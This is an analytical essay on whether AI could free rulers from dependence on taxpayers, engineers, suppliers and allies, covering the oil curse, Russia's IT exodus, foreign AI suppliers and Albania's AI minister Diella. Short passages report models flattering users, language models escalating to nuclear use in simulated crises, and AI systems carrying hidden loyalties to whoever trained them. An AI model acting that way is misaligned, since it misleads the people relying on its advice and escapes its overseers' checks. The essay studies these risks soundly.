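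Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons between countries leave out too much. For example, a country whose courts have always been weak might attract little business investment, so oil would make up most of its exports. The weak courts would also make it easier to rule without fair elections. Comparing this country with others would make oil look like the cause of authoritarian rule, when the cause was the weak courts.

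Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data that went back as far as 1800. If oil hinders democracy, a country should become less democratic as its oil income grows. They found this pattern in only eight of the 53 countries they studied that relied on oil or other minerals. In 19 countries democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Ross's results were vulnerable to the same objection, since he reported in a footnote to his 2001 article that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when the analysis allowed for permanent differences between countries.

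Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that each side was right about a different period. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, the governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

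Andersen and Ross also pointed out that comparing a country only with its own past can miss changes that oil prevented. An oil state that stayed autocratic through the 1980s and 1990s looks unchanged, but many similar states without oil became democracies in those years. They still found the post-1980 effect when they controlled for permanent differences between countries, which answers the main objection to the earlier work.

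Oil probably helps autocrats stay in power, but the effect is modest. Andersen and Ross estimate that since the mid-1980s oil explains about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil producers. It is unclear how much of this effect comes from low taxes. When Ross added taxation to the 2001 analysis, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17%, and the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Oil also pays for patronage and weapons. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have more soldiers.

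### How far AI income resembles oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the argument to AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine argue that a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to build schools. They expect AI's effect to be worse than oil's, because AI doesn't run out and could eventually replace the people who operate it. Oil states still need oil workers. When Kuwait's went on strike in April 2016, the country's oil production fell by more than half on the first day.

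Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue. If taxes on AI companies provided a similar share in other countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had arrived.

But an AI company needs customers, and most of those customers depend on ordinary people's spending. An accounting firm that pays for AI agents, for example, has clients who run shops and restaurants. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and most of it comes from wages. If AI eliminated those wages and no other income replaced them, many of the businesses that buy AI would lose their own customers. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that states, companies and very rich people could instead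 trade among themselves in land, energy, computing power and robots. That seems possible in the long run, but today's AI companies could not survive on such trade.

A small country can avoid this problem by selling abroad, as Kuwait does with oil, but it then depends on reaching foreign buyers. In 2026 the war between the United States and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Kuwait exports its oil. Continuum Economics' *Kuwait Country Risk Rating* forecast that Kuwait's GDP would fall by 15% to 20% that year. Computing services are delivered over cables, so they don't need a strait, but a foreign government could ban its companies from buying them. Providing these services also requires a steady supply of chips and electricity, whereas oil can be left in the ground until there is a buyer.

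Oil and AI differ more in who owns them. Oil belongs to whoever controls the territory, and it seems to have begun helping autocrats stay in power only after their governments took the profits from foreign companies. Most of the profit from AI in 2026 goes to companies in a few countries, above all the United States. Most other governments are therefore in a worse position than the oil states of the 1950s, which had oil in their own territory. A government could seize a foreign company's data centre, but it would get only ageing chips and perhaps a copy of a model that the company would soon replace.

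Even the American government may find AI profits harder to tax than oil, because a company can register its software in a country with lower taxes, while an oil field can't move. Von Knebel describes an argument that elites find democracy less threatening when their wealth is mobile, because they can escape high taxes. By that reasoning, AI wealth might make its owners less inclined than oil-rich elites to support a dictator. Its mobility would also limit what a dictator could collect from them.

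Rulers with similar amounts of oil money have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who fear a revolt spend more on welfare, and Oman's sultan had faced a communist-backed rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s.

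Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect plots early and suppress uprisings with autonomous drones. But suppressing uprisings still takes many willing people. Until machines can do it, a ruler who no longer needs taxpayers still has reason to keep them reasonably content. Kuwait's government kept up its spending during the recession of 2026 "to ensure social and political stability", according to Continuum Economics.

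### How much still depends on wages

The United States has the most AI income to tax, but its government still lives mainly on wages. In the 2025 fiscal year it collected about $5.2 trillion. Payroll taxes, nearly all of them on wages, brought in about $1.75 trillion and the individual income tax about $2.65 trillion. If 70% of the income tax fell on wages and the rest on investments and business income, the revenue from labour in trillions of dollars was

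1.75 + 0.7 × 2.65 ≈ 3.6

or about 69% of the total. Corporate income tax provided about 9%.

Wages are slowly shrinking as a share of the economy. Employees' pay and benefits make up about half of US gross domestic income, down from about 58% in 1970, and most of that fall came before language models existed. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at about 60%, but their measure also counts part of what self-employed people earn.

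AI's ability to do paid work has grown much faster. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Its 240 projects come from fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of them. By late 2026 the best agents' success rate was many times higher, though they still failed on most projects.

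A client would still need someone to identify the projects that fell short. The index also leaves out work that requires a lot of discussion with the client, so its scores don't measure what share of remote workers AI could replace. But even an agent that fails most of the time can let one freelancer do the work of two. If scores keep rising at close to this rate, remote work will soon be a poor tax base.

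In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. These jobs probably provide an even larger share of income tax, since the top tenth of earners pay about 70% of it. Automating office work would therefore cut income tax revenue by a larger share than it cut jobs. It would still leave the jobs that somebody has to do in person, which pay more than half of all wages.

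Some factories already run with very few people. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since 2001, and its machines can work unattended for up to 30 days. In 2024 the Chinese company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing. Xiaomi said the factory could run around the clock with almost nobody on the production line and make ten million phones a year. Both factories make large numbers of nearly identical products and need technicians when something breaks.

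Factories that run without workers are also exceptions. Factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics, yet China's manufacturers still employ over 100 million people. Even if every American factory ran without workers, about nine in ten American jobs would remain, including those of builders, nurses and plumbers, who work in places not designed for robots. Drago and Laine expect AI to take over office jobs first, starting with the most junior, and think robots will take longer.

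### How much AI profit would replace taxes on labour

The profit a government would need is its revenue from labour divided by the rate at which it can tax profit. The table uses the $3.6 trillion in labour revenue estimated above and compares the result with the profits of all American companies, about $4 trillion a year.

| Tax rate on AI-related profit | Profit needed | Multiple of all current US profits |
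|---|---|---|
| 11%, about what corporate tax takes now | $33 trillion | 8 |
| 21%, the legal federal rate | $17 trillion | 4 |
| 78%, Norway's rate on oil profits | $4.6 trillion | 1.2 |

AI companies earn far less than this. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, made a profit of well over $100 billion in the year to January 2026. Taking all of it would have replaced only about 3% of the government's revenue from labour.

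But profits would grow if companies stopped paying wages. American employers spend about $16 trillion a year on pay and benefits, so the federal government collects between 22 and 23 cents in taxes on labour for each dollar they spend. Suppose AI took over half of the work, and the $8 trillion that employers saved became profit. The government would lose $1.8 trillion in taxes on labour and gain $0.9 trillion by taxing the new profit at 11%. It could close the gap by taxing that profit at about 23% instead, a far lower rate than Norway charges oil companies.

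Much of the $8 trillion might never become taxable profit. Competition would force companies to pass some of it on to customers as lower prices, and companies would spend some on computing power and book some through foreign subsidiaries. Automation could therefore leave a government poorer at first and more anxious to keep people in work, the opposite of what Drago and Laine predict. Their argument would begin to apply once the government learned to tax AI profits or owned the companies.

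A ruler who relied on such taxes would need the cooperation of a few companies instead of about 160 million workers. The companies could threaten to move or hide their profits, which most employees can't do because their employers send the tax straight to the government. But a ruler can arrest a few executives or take over their companies, as Russia's government did with the oil company Yukos in the early 2000s.

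Small states could live on AI income much sooner. Kuwait's oil revenue of $44 billion was less than half of Nvidia's annual profit, but it came to about $28,000 for each Kuwaiti citizen. Kuwait also earns income from a sovereign wealth fund that invests around the world, which is closer to what AI might provide. The IMF estimates that the fund held assets worth 640% of GDP, or about $1 trillion, at the end of 2025. A return of 4.4% a year would match the oil revenue. A monarchy with a fund that size could put much of it into AI companies and live on the returns, without taxing its citizens or building its own model. But it would need the countries where those companies operate to keep respecting its ownership. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

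## Why automated states still need engineers and suppliers, as Russia and the Gulf show

A ruler who could do without taxpayers, clerks and riot police would still depend on the people who keep the machines working. Some are the ruler's own subjects, who can leave the country. Others work for foreign companies, which have to obey foreign governments.

### How Russia tried to keep its programmers

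Programmers left Russia in large numbers after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to The Bell's *Russia's IT exodus and the Kremlin's futile efforts to reverse it*, the communications ministry said that about 10% of the IT workforce, or more than 100,000 people, left that year and did not return. A source close to the ministry said that 35,000 left in the spring. Another 70,000 to 80,000 left in September, when Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation of reservists.

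The ministry had reason to understate the losses, and independent data suggest it did not exaggerate them. Researchers in Austria looked at profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. By October 2022, 13.2% of programmers from Russia had changed their home country, and another 13.2% had deleted any reference to Russia. Some in the second group may have stayed in Russia but preferred not to mention it.

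The government responded mainly with rewards. In spring 2022 it exempted graduates under 27 who had worked at an IT company for at least a year from conscription, as The Moscow Times' *Russia plays tug of war* reported at the time. A month later it began subsidising mortgages for IT workers, with interest capped at 5%. It also exempted their employers from taxes. During the September mobilisation, IT specialists could get a deferral, according to OSW's *Mobilisation in Russia* (2023), though so could workers in arms factories and some other industries.

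The mobilisation still drove out about twice as many IT specialists as the invasion had, and men in this second wave outnumbered women two to one. Many of them evidently did not trust the exemption, or did not want to wait to find out whether it covered them.

In December 2022 Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad and that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Minister: 10% of IT specialists left Russia* (2022). If so, Russian companies had lost the work of only about 20,000 people. But Russian police cannot easily arrest an engineer who works from Armenia, which may be why officials tried to restrict remote work from abroad.

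Official claims about how many came back conflict. In May 2022, before the second wave, Shadayev said 80% had returned, and ten days later the prime minister said 85%. The journalists Soldatov and Borogan point out that in June a deputy prime minister denied there had been an exodus, while a deputy interior minister said Russia was short of 170,000 IT workers. By April 2024 the ministry was saying that two thirds of everyone who had left in 2022 had returned, according to Interfax's *Two thirds of IT specialists who left Russia in 2022 returned* (2024). The ministry also said the number of IT personnel had grown by 13% in 2023, to 857,000.

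Even if that growth is real, the new workers may not have replaced the ones who left. In late 2022 a careers consultant described a critical shortage of mid-level and senior developers alongside a surplus of juniors, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* (2023). Universities can train more juniors in a few years, but senior developers also need many years of work experience. It is also hard to say how many people the government's rewards brought back, since some probably returned because they ran out of money or could not get a visa.

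The mortgages were generous. In October 2026 an ordinary mortgage cost between 17% and 25% a year, according to the Russian technology site CNews, while IT workers paid at most 6%. On the largest subsidised loan available in a big city, nine million rubles, the difference from an ordinary loan at 20% came to

9,000,000 × (0.20 − 0.06) = 1,260,000

rubles in the first year. That was 70% of the annual salary of someone who earned just enough to qualify.

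More than 100,000 people have used the mortgage programme, which will cost the government 77.8 billion rubles in 2026, The Moscow Times' Russian service reported. Although that is only about 1% of the expected budget deficit, the government is considering ending the programme in December, four years early. Officials had not made a final decision as of October, according to Meduza's *Russian government seeks early end to subsidized mortgages for IT workers* (2026). The exemption from conscription continues, and the military register now applies it automatically, according to Алешин (2026), in *Более 350 тыс. россиян получили отсрочку от призыва без визита в военкомат*.

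These benefits also give the state a hold over recipients. They go only to employees of companies that the digital ministry has accredited, so an engineer who quits in protest may be drafted and face a much larger mortgage payment.

### The argument about digital praetorians

In October 2026, Gunitsky and Schneier used the Russian case to argue that a dictator who automates replaces many unreliable servants with a few whom he is even less able to check. AI systems must be built, maintained and retrained by a small staff of engineers and data scientists, whose work is too technical for the ruler to judge. Gunitsky and Schneier call this staff digital praetorians, after the Roman emperors' bodyguard, which became powerful enough to sell the throne.

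Engineers who run a surveillance system can change what the ruler sees, which threats the system flags and whom the police arrest, without anyone in the palace noticing. Gunitsky and Schneier apply this to the mutiny of June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, sent his men toward Moscow. Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on software that sorts intercepted messages and camera footage, and engineers who had made a deal with the rebels could delay its alerts by a few hours.

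An AI system may need only a few engineers, but Russia offered benefits to hundreds of thousands. Gunitsky argues that this is because a regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need and can't train replacements quickly. That is plausible, but the government also had simpler reasons. Western software companies were leaving Russia, its banks and factories needed programmers, and IT was one of the faster-growing parts of the economy. Most of the people who got cheap mortgages had nothing to do with surveillance.

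The Russian engineers also used their power only to leave. They did not stop the war or, as far as anyone knows, sabotage the state's systems. The case is good evidence that a government will pay to keep its engineers, but not that they can control it.

Secret sabotage differs from a strike in how many people it takes. A strike needs a blocking group, but a single engineer might be able to delay an alert. Suppose six engineers can change the live system and each has a 1% chance of being disloyal. The chance that at least one of them is disloyal is

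1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

If every change needs a second engineer's approval, at least two of the six have to be disloyal, and the chance of that falls to about 0.15%. Many software companies already require such approval. It protects the ruler less if the engineers are friends or approve each other's changes without reading them.

Rulers have other ways to check on engineers. They can run two systems with separate teams and compare the alerts, or telephone a governor. Engineers would find it especially hard to hide an armed column on a motorway, since Russians posted videos of Prigozhin's men within hours. They could more easily hide a quiet plot among officers, because the ruler would not know to look for it.

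Unlike the Roman praetorians, who had swords, engineers can blind a ruler but need someone else to take the palace, such as the rebels in Gunitsky and Schneier's example. If machines also did the guarding, engineers might not need an ally, because those who maintained the guards' software could perhaps turn the guards against the ruler.

### When the engineers work for a foreign company

Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI systems, so they have to rent them. Even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the leading models. The UAE wants AI agents to take over much of its administration, but OpenAI and the American software company Oracle will operate the giant data centre it is getting in Abu Dhabi. Gunitsky concludes that the AI systems protecting a Gulf monarchy would be partly under US control.

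The US government can quickly cut off access to AI models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, including Americans, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

The order covered two models from one company, so a customer could have moved to a weaker model or another supplier. Switching would be harder for a ministry that had dismissed its clerks and built its work around one model. The ministry would have to test the new model on every task, and might find that the new model applied the rules differently. An order covering all American companies would leave the ministry with much less choice.

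A ruler can reduce this risk by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so no foreign company can switch it off. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has published its own open-weight models, called Falcon, since 2023. But a ruler who runs a model at home instead of renting one from a foreign company depends on local engineers, the digital praetorians, to run and update it.

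The American government's dispute with Anthropic showed that it has a similar fear about its own suppliers. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

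The majority's view that a supplier's influence over its models is a security risk could apply to any company that updates a model after selling it, even one that has never objected to an order. A government that followed this view consistently would have to take over the models it used, which would require its own engineers, or stop accepting updates and let the models slowly become obsolete.

For now, a government can punish a supplier because it has others to choose from. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in ability for the last couple of years. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge one. Police and armies might then have to rely on one company to protect them from everyone else's AI and from its own. Cotra writes that if the company had trained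 its models to obey its chief executive, the government would be run as though by double agents.

Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outsider would have to check that they complied. One reader replied that governments are more likely to nationalise the companies, which would give a president the power that Cotra fears in a chief executive. Nationalisation seems at least as likely, because governments already have police and courts, while the company would still have to develop its superior AI. But governments would have to act before they came to depend on the company.

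### When AI could replace the engineers

How long rulers will need engineers depends partly on how soon AI can do the engineers' work. The best evidence comes from the companies that build AI. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. The table gives its estimates, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

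| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. A government that rents or downloads a model doesn't need to train one, but somebody has to write and repair the code that serves it. AI therefore seems weakest at some of the work a ruler would need most, though 25% is an average, and governments may need simpler code than OpenAI does.

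As with civil servants, automating half of the tasks would not remove half of the jobs, and somebody would have to notice which tasks had failed. Long jobs make this more important. If a job has ten steps and an agent succeeds at each with a probability of 79%, it completes the whole job without help only

0.79¹⁰ ≈ 9%

of the time. Agents can often notice a mistake and try again, so the real figure may be much higher. But on a job like this, even a good agent would still need somebody it could call.

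Replacing engineers this way also takes a lot of computing power. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, and quotes the statement that "humans are still central to AI development". A ruler who employed fewer engineers would depend more on the suppliers of chips and electricity.

Other companies have measured this differently. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

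These figures are compatible because they measure different things. OpenAI counted tasks that agents finished alone, Anthropic estimated how much work Claude led, and DeepMind counted changes that still involved people. An engineer who spends five minutes correcting an agent's plan would count as contributing in DeepMind's figure, even if the agent did the next five hours of work. All three companies still need engineers, but the share of work that agents can do at OpenAI and Anthropic has risen quickly. In November, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reached a similar conclusion in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and added that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

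If the trend continues, AI may be able to maintain a government's software within a few years. The ruler would no longer need most of the engineers' labour, but would still have to trust somebody, because an AI engineer's work would be at least as hard to check as a human's. Forethought warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Whoever trained the AI engineer would then have the influence that Gunitsky and Schneier attribute to human engineers, perhaps over every system it maintained.

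### Who keeps the data centres running

Software cannot replace a broken cooling pump. A single rack of the latest AI chips can give off more than 100 kilowatts of heat, about as much as forty electric kettles running at once, and it has to shut down within minutes if the cooling fails. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading for about ten hours at CME, one of the world's largest futures markets.

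Governments can suffer much longer failures. In September 2025 a fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre while workers were moving lithium batteries. The fire knocked out about 700 systems, and most were still down two weeks later. The government had skilled people and plenty of money, but software could not restore systems whose computers had burned.

Few people work in a data centre once it is running. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that a huge AI data centre in Abilene, Texas, would take about 1,500 people to build but only about 100 to operate. If each works 40 hours a week, about 24 are there at any moment. The 100 workers could cause a great deal of trouble by walking out, but a government could probably replace them with other electricians and cooling technicians, or with army engineers.

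A data centre might run for a long time without engineers or suppliers. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands for two years. Only about one in 140 of the servers failed, an eighth of the rate in a similar group on land. The sea cooled the container, but its electricity came by cable from the shore, so people still had to run the power stations. The servers were also much simpler than today's AI systems.

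AI chips fail more often. While training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta used 16,384 of them for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these, and only three required significant work by people. Faulty chips caused 148. At that rate, about 6% of the chips would fail in a year, so a ruler who could not get spare parts would still have most of the computing power several years later.

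Russia's airlines have survived a similar boycott. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying them with parts in 2022, but the airlines have kept most of their Western aircraft flying by buying parts through other countries and stripping grounded planes. A ruler could do the same with chips, or stockpile them in advance.

Making new chips is much harder. Nearly all of the most advanced ones come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company with more than 80,000 employees. Its plants are already highly automated, with vehicles on overhead rails carrying silicon wafers between machines, but engineers have to maintain the machines. The most advanced machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, whose technicians help maintain them.

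In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. American equipment makers withdrew their staff from some Chinese plants within days. The plants had trouble expanding, but China developed more of its own equipment, and in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. Most other countries could not have done this, because they lack China's engineers and factories.

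The table gives rough estimates of how soon each group's refusal would affect a government that relies on AI in late 2026.

| Who refuses | When the government would notice |
|---|---|
| A foreign company that runs the model | At once |
| Power station and grid workers | Hours to days, once the grid fails and backup generators run out of fuel |
| Cooling and electrical crews | At the first serious fault, perhaps weeks later |
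| Software engineers | At the next fault or necessary change, in days to months |
| Suppliers of spare parts | Months to years |
| Makers of new chips | Years, as rivals get better ones |

Robots do little of the repair work. Mechanical arms have fetched tapes in data archives for decades, and a data centre company in Utah has used robot dogs to patrol its buildings and check temperatures. Some operators have tested robots that swap failed disks. These machines work in places designed for them, with parts of a standard size. A technician repairing a leaking pipe may have to find the leak, reach behind other equipment and improvise a part.

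Operators could make maintenance easier for robots by building data centres from identical modules that a machine can pull out and replace. Somebody would still have to repair the modules and the power lines and water pipes outside. But electricians and plumbers are much more common than people who can retrain a surveillance system, and an official can tell whether a pump works. A ruler may need repair crews for longer than software engineers but have less to fear from them.

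## What Albania's AI minister shows about replacing advisers and allies

Engineers may influence what a ruler sees, but ministers, generals and party bosses usually have more power because they advise the ruler and persuade others to support him or her. In September 2025, Albania's elected prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and said it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

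### What Diella does and who is responsible for it

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helps people find the right form. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which manages the state's computer systems, developed it with Microsoft using OpenAI's language models. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, writes that Diella technically "remains a chatbot", and quotes an IT expert who knows of no public evidence that it makes decisions on its own. The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, is seeking €1 million in court. She says she agreed to their use for a website assistant for one year, not for a minister.

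Diella has no legal authority of its own. Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, Vox News reported, and the cabinet that President Bajram Begaj approved did not include Diella, according to DW. A decree of 12 September, which AI World quotes, instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. When journalists asked Begaj whether this broke the constitution, he avoided calling Diella's role a ministerial post, Courthouse News reported.

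Diella has not taken over procurement either. In a speech on the Albanian Council of Ministers' website, Rama said much of the procurement process no longer involved people, but a commission would still make the final decision using information from Diella. His economy minister was more cautious, saying she hoped to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. On 17 November 2026, Rama promised a second avatar, Gjoni, to work on tenders and repeated that people would make the decisions, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*.

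Rama's government also took purchasing away from the ministries and gave it to a single central body, which may have mattered more than appointing an AI minister. Ministers who award contracts can reward friends and build a following, a problem in what Rama, quoted by Koha, calls "a country of cousins". Centralising the contracts weakens such ministers whether a person or a program evaluates the bids.

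In December 2025 a court put AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors accused them of working with criminal intermediaries to control tenders, according to Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025). They also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported in August 2026 that nobody had been indicted and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Nothing so far suggests that anyone tampered with Diella, though the investigation was still open in September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

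### What AI can already do for a ruler

People in a ruler's inner circle bring information, give advice, command followers of their own and lend the ruler legitimacy. During a miners' strike, for example, an interior minister might report how many miners have stopped work, recommend a pay offer and command the police. If the minister comes from the mining region, the miners may also trust the offer more.

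AI is already good at giving rulers information. It can read far more reports than any minister and has no career to protect. Fear can make human advisers nearly useless. Three days before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin questioned his security council on television, and his foreign intelligence chief stammered and gave the wrong answer until Putin corrected him. But an AI adviser still depends on reports from officials who may be just as frightened.

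Judgement is harder to measure, though forecasting offers a partial test. The Forecasting Research Institute asks people and AI models to predict events that have not happened yet. In October 2025 its superforecasters, people with outstanding records in such contests, had an error score of 0.081, where zero is perfect, and the best model scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026. A ruler may therefore soon have forecasts as good as the best people's, at least on questions with plenty of public evidence, which do not include whether a particular general is loyal.

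AI can also handle some kinds of strategy. In 2022 Meta's Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models reasoned in sophisticated ways about deception, but at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Nobody knows whether they would recommend more caution in a real crisis.

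Rulers who want honest advice also have to worry about flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering models more. A ruler who tries several models and keeps the favourite may therefore choose a flattering one, as rulers often have with human advisers. But a model is easier to test than a courtier. The ruler can present a plan as a rival's idea and see whether the model still endorses it.

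### Why rulers fear able advisers

Dictators often prefer loyal but mediocre advisers to able ones. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained this trade-off between loyalty and competence with a mathematical model. They argued that a capable adviser is dangerous partly because he is good at judging which plots will succeed.

Here is a simplified example. A plotter asks the ruler's vizier, or chief minister, to join a coup. Half of all plots are strong enough to succeed with the vizier's help. Joining a successful plot is worth 10 to the vizier, joining a failed one costs 20, and staying loyal is worth nothing extra. A vizier who cannot tell strong plots from weak ones would expect to get

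0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5

from joining, and so stays loyal. If the vizier judges plots correctly with probability q, joining one that looks strong is worth

10q − 20(1 − q)

which is positive when q is above two thirds. The ruler is safe with a vizier who is right 60% of the time, but not with one who is right 80% of the time. Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to choose mediocre advisers.

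An AI adviser with nothing to gain from a new ruler could be excellent at judging plots and still report every one, so the ruler would no longer have to choose between competence and loyalty. But subordinates could use AI too. A mediocre vizier who asked a good model which plots were likely to succeed might go from 60% accuracy to 80%, and he would still have his own ambitions. Unless the ruler could keep such models away from subordinates, AI might make the loyal but mediocre ones more dangerous.

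### Why a general is harder to replace than an adviser

Generals and party bosses matter to a ruler mainly because other people obey them. After two wars in Chechnya, the Kremlin let Akhmat Kadyrov, a former rebel, run the region, and later his son Ramzan. They were useful to Moscow because thousands of armed men answered to the family. An AI model that gave better advice about Chechnya would not have won the loyalty of any of those men.

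Suppose a general commands 10,000 soldiers who would follow him against the ruler. If AI plans battles better than he does, the ruler no longer needs his plans but still has to keep him content. If machines that obey the ruler directly then replace 6,000 of the soldiers, the general still has 4,000. The ruler can safely dismiss the general only when the remaining soldiers are too weak to pose a threat or would obey someone else.

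A ruler can replace a general without AI when soldiers obey whoever holds the office, as they sometimes do. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has removed many of his most senior generals, including Zhang Youxia, the army's top general, who came under investigation in January 2026. No troops are known to have rebelled. Other officers' expectations also matter, as they do in coups, because few people will follow a general whom everyone expects to fall.

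Politicians in democracies have followers too. In July 2022 dozens of British ministers and aides resigned within three days, and Boris Johnson announced that he would step down as prime minister. Software might have done some of the departed ministers' paperwork, but Johnson's members of parliament could still have removed him. Rama is in a similar position, because Diella has no vote in parliament. His Socialist Party won 83 of the 140 seats in 2025. If 14 of its members joined the other 57, they would have the 71 votes needed to elect a different prime minister.

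Diella has lent Rama a little legitimacy, mostly abroad. In February 2026 it won an award for government innovation in Dubai, from more than 1,500 entries. At home, opposition members protested when Rama's government played a video of Diella addressing parliament, and the session ended after 25 minutes. A respected judge or cleric gives a ruler legitimacy partly because people know the judge or cleric could have refused. An AI system could do the same only if people believed the ruler did not control its answers, but Albania's decree makes Rama responsible for Diella.

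### What a smaller coalition costs

If machines replaced a general's soldiers, the ruler would need fewer allies. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues, uses the term "winning coalition" for the supporters a ruler must keep satisfied. The ruler chooses them from a larger pool of people who could take their place.

Suppose the state has $1 billion a year to hand out, and the ruler needs W supporters from a pool of S people. A rival can offer to split the whole billion among W supporters in the first year. After that, the rival can pick a new coalition from the same pool, so a person who changed sides has only a W/S chance of staying in it. If people value next year's money at 90% of this year's, the ruler has to pay each supporter at least p a year, where

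p ÷ 0.1 = ($1 billion ÷ W) + 0.9 × (W ÷ S) × (p ÷ 0.1)

The left side is what a supporter gets from staying loyal over the years, and the right side is what changing sides would bring.

| Supporters needed | People in the pool | Yearly pay for each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | $36,000 | $182 million |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | $110,000 | $110 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | $1.01 million | $101 million |
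| 10 | 20 | $18.2 million | $182 million |

Shrinking the coalition from 1,000 people to 100 makes each remaining member nine times richer but saves the ruler only $9 million. The last row shows what might happen if automation left the ruler needing just ten people, but only 20 had the necessary skills. Those ten would cost as much as 5,000 ordinary supporters, because a rival would probably need them too and they know it. AI would save the ruler more if it also made the remaining allies easy to replace.

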